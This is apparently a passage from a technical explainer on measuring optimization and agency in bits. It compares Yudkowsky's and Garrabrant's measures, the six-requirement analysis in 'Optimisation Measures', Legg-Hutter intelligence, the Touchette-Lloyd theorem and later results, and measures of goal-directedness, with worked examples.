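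The two writers rejected the measure for another reason. They wrote that adding an outcome with zero probability and a terrible utility could make the score as low as one likes. Adding such an outcome actually raises the score, though the fact that an impossible outcome changes it at all is reason enough to distrust the formula. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10 and an added outcome at minus one million, all three real outcomes are about equally far above the worst, so the differences between their utilities have almost no effect. The shares become ordinary probabilities, and the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure to two decimal places. A commenter suggested measuring from the status quo instead of the worst outcome, but then the sum over all outcomes, which the formula divides by, is zero.

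John Wentworth had connected utilities with bits in a different way in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (February 2021). There, to optimize a system is to make its state cheaper to describe in a fixed code. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability q a description of log₂(1/q) bits. One can choose the code so that better outcomes have shorter descriptions, by designing it for the probabilities

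q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y

The description of x then has a length of

log₂(1/q(x)) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Since Z is the same for every outcome, minimizing the average description length is the same as maximizing expected utility. But each bit saved is one unit of utility, so the number of bits depends on how the utilities are scaled. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, so going from the worst outcome to the best saves 2 bits. Doubling the utilities raises the saving to 4 bits, although the preferences are the same. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept the equivalence, which is useful for translating between the two subjects, but conclude that it doesn't give a meaningful number of bits.

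### Six requirements

In August 2023 they approached the problem from the other end. *Optimisation Measures* sets out what a measure should do and then asks which measures are left. A measure here takes a baseline distribution, the distribution that an action achieves, and a utility function on a finite set of outcomes. It must satisfy six formal requirements:

1. Continuity: the score does not jump when the probabilities or utilities change slightly.
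2. Invariance under scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to every utility changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Convex-linearity: a gamble between two results scores the average of their scores, weighted by their chances.

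An informal seventh condition is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the achieved distribution, satisfies only the second, third and sixth conditions. It fails the fifth, for example, when three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even chance of the best or the worst has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

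The six together leave very little room. Convex-linearity means that the score of any action is an average of scores for individual outcomes. Those scores are numbers attached to outcomes, so they are themselves a utility function. By strict monotonicity, this function ranks all gambles in the same order as the original one. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two utility functions can do this only if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant, and the result must be

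OP = (expected utility achieved − baseline expected utility) ÷ scale

where the scale may depend on the baseline and the utilities, but must double when the utilities double. The example in *Optimisation Measures* uses the utility difference between two fixed outcomes as the scale. This does not quite work, because the difference can be zero or negative, and a negative scale would turn improvements into losses. The best utility minus the worst avoids the problem as long as the outcomes are not all equally good.

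No measure can satisfy the requirements for every utility function, as intended, if that includes functions that give all outcomes the same utility. Multiplying a utility function by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on leaves an action's score unchanged, by the second requirement, so by continuity that score must equal the action's score when every utility is zero. The same is true of the utility function with all its signs reversed, so an action must score the same under opposite preferences. But strict monotonicity requires the ranking of two actions to reverse when the preferences do, so these three of the six requirements contradict each other.

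Excluding constant utility functions removes the contradiction, and nobody needs to measure optimization for someone who is indifferent to everything. All six requirements can then hold, but only if the measure is a rescaled expected utility, so the result is not a strict impossibility, although the paper's full title uses the word "impossibility". Only the seventh requirement is in doubt, because a rescaled expected utility is hardly a new quantity. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel leave open whether a cleverer scale could make it interesting. Scaling by the difference between the best and worst utilities is a poor choice, because a terrible outcome drives the score towards zero even if it is impossible. The standard deviation of utility under the baseline would ignore impossible outcomes, but it is zero if the baseline assigns all probability to one outcome.

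One commenter questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. Someone who wants money could take a menial job, or could rob a person at gunpoint without getting caught, but make less money. The commenter asked why the robbery should count as less optimization when it is harder to pull off. The reply was that one might want to give credit only for useful achievements, but that the two requirements could probably be dropped if somebody had a clear idea of what the measure should capture instead.

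### Garrabrant's least disturbance

*Optimisation Measures* presents a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that drops convex-linearity. It starts with a measure that, regardless of the goal, tracks how much an action disturbs the world. The optimization in a result is the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. If a robot tidies a room and also paints the walls, but nobody cares about the walls, it gets credit only for tidying. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would make up the loss.

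The measure of disturbance is KL divergence, which says in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. For an improvement, the score is

OP = the smallest value of Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)) among distributions q at least as good as the one achieved

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and *Optimisation Measures* puts the baseline first where this formula puts q first. The difference is large. Take the tidying robot from before, in a room with a 1/2048 baseline probability of ending up tidy, and suppose that it succeeds only half the time. With q first, it scores

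½ log₂(½ ÷ 1/2048) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ 2047/2048) ≈ 4.5 bits

and a robot that always succeeds scores 11 bits, as it does under Yudkowsky's measure. With the baseline first, the half-successful robot gets 0.99 bits and the reliable one infinitely many.

The table compares the measures. In Garrabrant's scores, q comes first for improvements. For losses, the achieved distribution comes first and q second, as in *Optimisation Measures*. The reverse order would give a score of minus infinity to any process certain to end in one outcome worse than the baseline average. The first two columns of figures are for reaching the second best of three equally likely outcomes. Rescaled expected utility uses the best utility minus the worst as its scale and is not in bits.

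| Measure | Utilities 0, 9, 10 | Utilities 0, 1, 10 | Robot succeeds half the time | Robot always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, averaged | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Share of utility above the worst | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled expected utility | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Garrabrant | 0.33 | −0.51 | 4.5 | 11 |

Garrabrant's measure does what people wanted from utilities. A second-best outcome gets a positive score if it is nearly the best, and a negative score if it is barely above the worst, because the baseline would have done better on average. But the measure is not convex-linear, as the half-successful robot shows. A certain failure scores almost zero, so convex-linearity would require the robot to score half of 11 bits, or 5.5. It scores about one bit less because of the uncertainty about whether it will succeed. Without convex-linearity, individual outcomes can't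 be given scores that average to the score of an action, so one can't watch the robot finish and say how many bits that success was worth.

Putting q first also makes the score discontinuous. Suppose a process is certain to reach the best of three equally likely outcomes. It scores 1.58 bits if the second best is even slightly worse, but 0.58 bits if the two are equally good. With the baseline first, the score is infinite in both cases, so there is no jump.

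### One step after another

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended their work on the subject with *Optimisation Measures* and gave three reasons why the project might be misguided. First, utility functions may already be the right way to formalize optimization, since they measure it directly. Second, Altair may be right that optimization concerns orderings and not utilities at all. Third, they worried that they had copied the form of information theory without its substance, and that a search for the right measure needs a practical problem to test candidates against.

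They recommended that anyone continuing the work look at several steps of optimization in a row. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. Under a similar rule for optimization, going from a first distribution to a third might score the same as going from the first to a second and then from the second to the third. They had not worked out how to state such a rule, but suspected that Altair's 2012 condition about exponential growth would follow from something like it.

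The robot example shows how demanding this version of the rule is. Suppose one robot raises the probability of a tidy room from 1/2048 to 1/2, and a second robot raises it from 1/2 to 1. Under Garrabrant's measure, the steps score 4.5 bits and 1 bit, for a total of 5.5, but a single robot that did the whole job would score 11. Under Yudkowsky's averaged measure, the steps score 5.5 and 1, for a total of 6.5, which is also well short of 11. Altair's relative optimization is additive, but only for a sequence of definite states measured against one fixed baseline. Of the measures in the table that give the robot a positive score, only rescaled expected utility satisfies the rule, with two steps of about 0.5 that add up to 1.

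## From optimization to agents: intelligence and information about the environment

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system, but it learns nothing on the way. Vanessa Kosoy views agency as optimization plus learning, and thinks Flint's definition leaves out the learning. An agent does well in many environments without being told in advance which one it is in.

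### Success in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put a similar idea into a formula in 2007. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

An environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The agent has to work out from the observations and rewards which environment it is in.

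Suppose there are only two environments, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. A specialist scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and a generalist scores 0.7 in both. A test in only the first environment would favor the specialist, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives the specialist 0.5 and the generalist 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525. However, the rewards come from the environment, so an agent that ignores them and pursues its own goal gets a low score no matter how well it achieves that goal.

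The weights also depend on which universal computer runs the programs. If the second environment needs one more bit on another computer, its weight falls to 1/8, and the specialist scores higher, 0.5 to 0.44. Switching computers changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but 100 extra bits would divide a weight by 2^100. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

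Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization in October 2008, shortly after proposing the measure in bits. "Cross-domain" means that the system can optimize in many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and learn to build either. "Efficient" refers to the resources a system uses, so if two systems achieve the same results, the one that uses less computing power is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula ignores computing power, so a program's score doesn't fall if it thinks for a century before each move. But Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify how to weight the domains or how to add up different kinds of resources.

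### Does strong optimization require a model?

These definitions concern only what a system achieves. In 2021, John Wentworth proposed looking for selection theorems, which are results of the form "anything that performs this well must have this internal property". Altair's agent structure problem, from 2024, is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with parts such as a model of its surroundings and a process that uses the model to choose actions. An obvious counterexample is a table that lists a good action for every possible situation. Altair hopes to exclude such tables by limiting the length of the policy's description, since a table grows with the number of situations it covers.

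A more modest question is whether a strong optimizer must have information about its environment. In 2023, Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits lets a system perform at most n more bits of optimization. To count bits of optimization, Wentworth gives the system a random goal and asks how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. For example, suppose the system picks 0 or 1, and the outcome is whether its pick matches a hidden coin flip. A system that can't see the coin can't change the odds of a match, so it performs 0 bits of optimization. If it can see the coin, it can produce a match or a mismatch depending on its goal, so it performs 1 bit.

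Wentworth then found a counterexample in which 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimization. A system can send a million-bit message, but the message gets through only with the right 50-bit password. If the system has to guess the password, it succeeds about once in 10^15 tries, averaging about a billionth of a bit of optimization. If it observes the password first, it gets the full million bits.

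There is no fixed limit on how much optimization even a single observed bit can add. Suppose the system picks a string of a million bits, and the environment replaces it with zeros unless its last bit matches a hidden coin flip. If the system doesn't see the coin, about half of its strings get through, and it achieves about 500,000 bits of optimization. If it sees the coin, it achieves 999,999. Wentworth came to expect that one observed bit can roughly double the optimization, which is correct to within 2 bits for a fair coin flip. A system that can't see the coin can act on a guess, which is right half the time. It then achieves at least half the optimization of a system that sees the coin, minus at most 1 bit because the onlooker doesn't know whether the guess was right.

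One commenter felt that the password example was a cheat because it describes a lock, and locks are built so that a small key has a large effect. Another replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process takes few bits, yet lets people make large amounts of ammonia for fertilizer and explosives. The first commenter answered that this is knowledge of how the world works, not of its present state, and that a chemist must still know what is in the tank.

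### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had already proved a limit of a different kind in 2004. They consider an environment in a random state X, an action A and the environment's next state Y. A policy is a rule for choosing the action. A blind policy ignores X, while a sighted one depends on it. Earplugs are like a blind policy, because they muffle every sound in the same way. Noise-cancelling headphones are like a sighted one, because they measure the incoming sound and produce its opposite. The theorem states that

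H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

H is entropy, I is mutual information, and B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. If a policy reduces entropy by k bits more than B, its actions must carry at least k bits of information about the state.

*Proof Explained*, a walkthrough from Dovetail, sets out the argument. Take only the occasions on which a sighted policy chooses one particular action. On those occasions the results are the same as for a blind policy that always chooses that action, starting from the states in which the sighted policy would have chosen it. The entropy reduction on those occasions is therefore at most B. Averaging over all actions gives

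H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

where H(X|A) is the average entropy of X that remains once one knows the action. This equals H(X) − I(X; A). Since knowing the action can't raise the entropy of Y on average, H(Y|A) is at most H(Y), and the theorem follows.

The walkthrough uses a guessing game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five bits, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player who knows nothing can do no better than to enter the same string every time, such as 11111, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. If a player sees the first four bits, copies them and guesses that the last one is 1, the output is 00000 with probability 17/32, and 15 other strings have probability 1/32 each, so the entropy falls to 2.83 bits.

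This is a reduction of 2.17 bits. The best blind reduction is 1 bit, which a player gets by entering 11111 when the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111. An observer can therefore conclude that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. The true figure is 4 bits. The observer can raise the lower bound to 3 bits by having the computer pick only strings that end in 1, because the player then always guesses correctly and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero. Using H(Y|A) in place of H(Y) also improves the original estimate, to 3.06 bits. But this requires watching the player's actions, and an observer who can do that could usually work out the mutual information directly.

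The bound is tight if the game penalizes wrong guesses. Suppose the computer responds to each one with a random string other than 00000. No blind policy can then reduce entropy from any starting distribution, so B is 0. With strings that end in 1, the player's 4-bit reduction implies the full 4 bits of information.

This version also shows why B has to cover all starting distributions. Suppose the computer picks either 01111 or 11111 with equal probability. A player who sees which string was picked can reduce the entropy from 1 bit to zero. A blind player can do no better than guess one of the two, which raises the entropy to 3.48 bits. One bit of information therefore changes the final entropy by 3.48 bits, so the theorem would be false if B meant the best blind result from the same starting distribution.

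For the same reason, the password example doesn't contradict the theorem. In that example, a machine erases a million random bits when someone enters the right 50-bit password. One possible starting distribution makes a particular password certain, and a blind policy that always enters that password erases all the bits, so B is already a million bits. Someone who enters the right password on the real machine also removes a million bits of entropy, which is no more than B, so the theorem doesn't imply that this person knew anything about the password.

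*Proof Explained* suggests restating the theorem for expected utility, but a commenter pointed out that the direct translation is useless. Expected utility is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action, so it can't exceed the gain of the best pair. A blind policy achieves that gain if the environment starts in that pair's state and the policy always takes its action. No sighted policy can beat this baseline, so the result never implies that a policy has any information about the environment.

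### Comparing a policy with its own blind version

Wentworth and David Lorell avoid this difficulty by keeping the starting distribution fixed. They compare a system with a blind copy that takes each action as often as the system does but ignores its observations. Their do-divergence theorem states that the KL divergence of the system's outcomes from the blind copy's is at most the mutual information between the system's actions and observations. If Maxwell's demon sorts n molecules into one half of a container, each molecule is twice as likely to end up in that half as it would be with blind sorting. The divergence is then n bits, so the demon's actions must carry at least n bits of information about its observations.

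The table compares how much information the two theorems imply in the examples above, in bits.

| Example | Actual information | Touchette–Lloyd | Do-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guessing game, all strings | 4 | 1.17 | 1.64 |
| Original guessing game, strings ending in 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Password that erases a million bits | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The blind copy almost never opens the lock, so opening it every time is strong evidence of knowing the password. Calculating do-divergence requires knowing how often the system takes each action and what would happen if it took them blindly. Do-divergence doesn't involve a goal, so a system that used its observations to make things as bad as possible could have just as large a divergence.

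In 2026, a Dovetail research fellow proved a version of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem that does include a goal, in the form of a probability distribution over outcomes. A policy's loss is the KL divergence between the goal distribution and the distribution that the policy achieves, with the goal first, averaged over the states of the environment. The result has the form

mutual information ≥ lowest loss of any blind policy − loss of this policy − correction

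The correction shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the goal, but the fellow shows that it can't be left out. For a policy that achieves the goal exactly, the mutual information is at least the lowest blind loss.

Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella when it is raining or without one when it isn't. Staying at home counts as failure. A blind policy can do no better than take the umbrella half the time, for a loss of 1 bit. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time whatever the weather, its actions must carry at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives no lower bound on this information, because an agent that always stays at home always fails, so its outcome has zero entropy even though it uses no information about the weather. Do-divergence also gives 0.92 bits if the agent never stays at home.

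Low entropy can also be the wrong target. In poker, for example, good play with some hands means folding, calling and raising with particular probabilities, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. Another advantage of the new version is that the fellow gives a step-by-step method that converges to the lowest blind loss, provided that every outcome the goal calls for is possible, whereas finding B in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem means searching over all starting distributions.

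### From information to a world model

A player can have information about the environment and still use it badly. In the original guessing game, a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of information about the string. But the guess is always wrong, so the player does worse than someone who guesses blindly. To do well, a player needs both information about the game's state and actions that suit its rules.

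The Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers a single step and information about the current state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, ask instead how much information a policy carries about the rules by which the environment changes. They assume an environment with n states and m actions, and a uniform distribution over the possible rules. A policy that assigns one action to each state and is optimal for some non-constant reward function then carries exactly n log₂ m bits about the rules. There are m^n ways to assign one action to each state, and each is equally likely to be optimal under the uniform distribution, so learning which one is optimal provides log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits.

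With 10 states and 4 actions, this comes to 20 bits. A full model would take much more, since listing the results of all 40 combinations of state and action takes 133 bits even if every result is deterministic. The policy itself can be a plain table of ten actions, so an observer can infer the 20 bits from it even if nothing inside the system makes predictions.

Richens, Everitt and Abel, in *General agents need world models*, prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals. Any agent able to generalize to goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and one can extract the model from its policy by offering it a choice of goals. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time. One can ask the agent to try the action 100 times and let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent's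 first move shows which goal it has chosen. A capable agent switches goals when k is near 70, which reveals its estimate of the probability. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a talk in which Santiago Cifuentes extends the main result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can only partly observe.

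This result is closer to a selection theorem about agents than a bound on mutual information is, but it doesn't settle the agent structure problem. A table with an entry for every goal and situation would give the same answers. One could extract the model from the table's behaviour, even though no separate part of the table works as a model.

### Measuring goals through choices

Another approach is to measure how well a goal accounts for a system's choices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Given a utility function, they predict that the system favours actions with higher expected utility but is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better this predicts the system's actions than assuming that it picks among them uniformly at random. For a single decision in state s, the prediction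 is

q(a|s) = 2^(β × expected utility of a in s) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all actions

The number β sets how strongly the system favours better actions, and one chooses the β that fits best. The score is the average of log₂(q(a|s) × number of actions) over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on the left or the right. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores 1 bit, and if it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero. The score doesn't fall if a trapdoor stops the mouse from reaching the cheese nine times out of ten, because going towards the cheese is still the better choice. Yudkowsky's averaged measure, with random choices as the baseline, would fall from 1 bit to 0.43.

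The score still depends on the utility function. A mouse that always goes left scores zero if the utility depends only on getting the cheese, but 1 bit if the utility is higher on the left. MacDermott and colleagues also allow a class of utility functions, or a set of variables that the utility may depend on, instead of a single known function. But someone still has to decide whether those variables include the mouse's position.

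In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues used a related method to infer the probability that an observed system is an agent and not "just a device". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* differs in that its measure applies to any variables in a causal model and derives its predictions from the principle of maximum entropy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) groups the measure with accounts that justify ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. It contrasts these with attempts to find goals inside the system. Yudkowsky's 2026 description of optimization as a viewpoint belongs with the first group. A lookup table that produced the same choices as the mouse would get the same goal-directedness score, so even a perfect score does not show how a system arrives at its choices.
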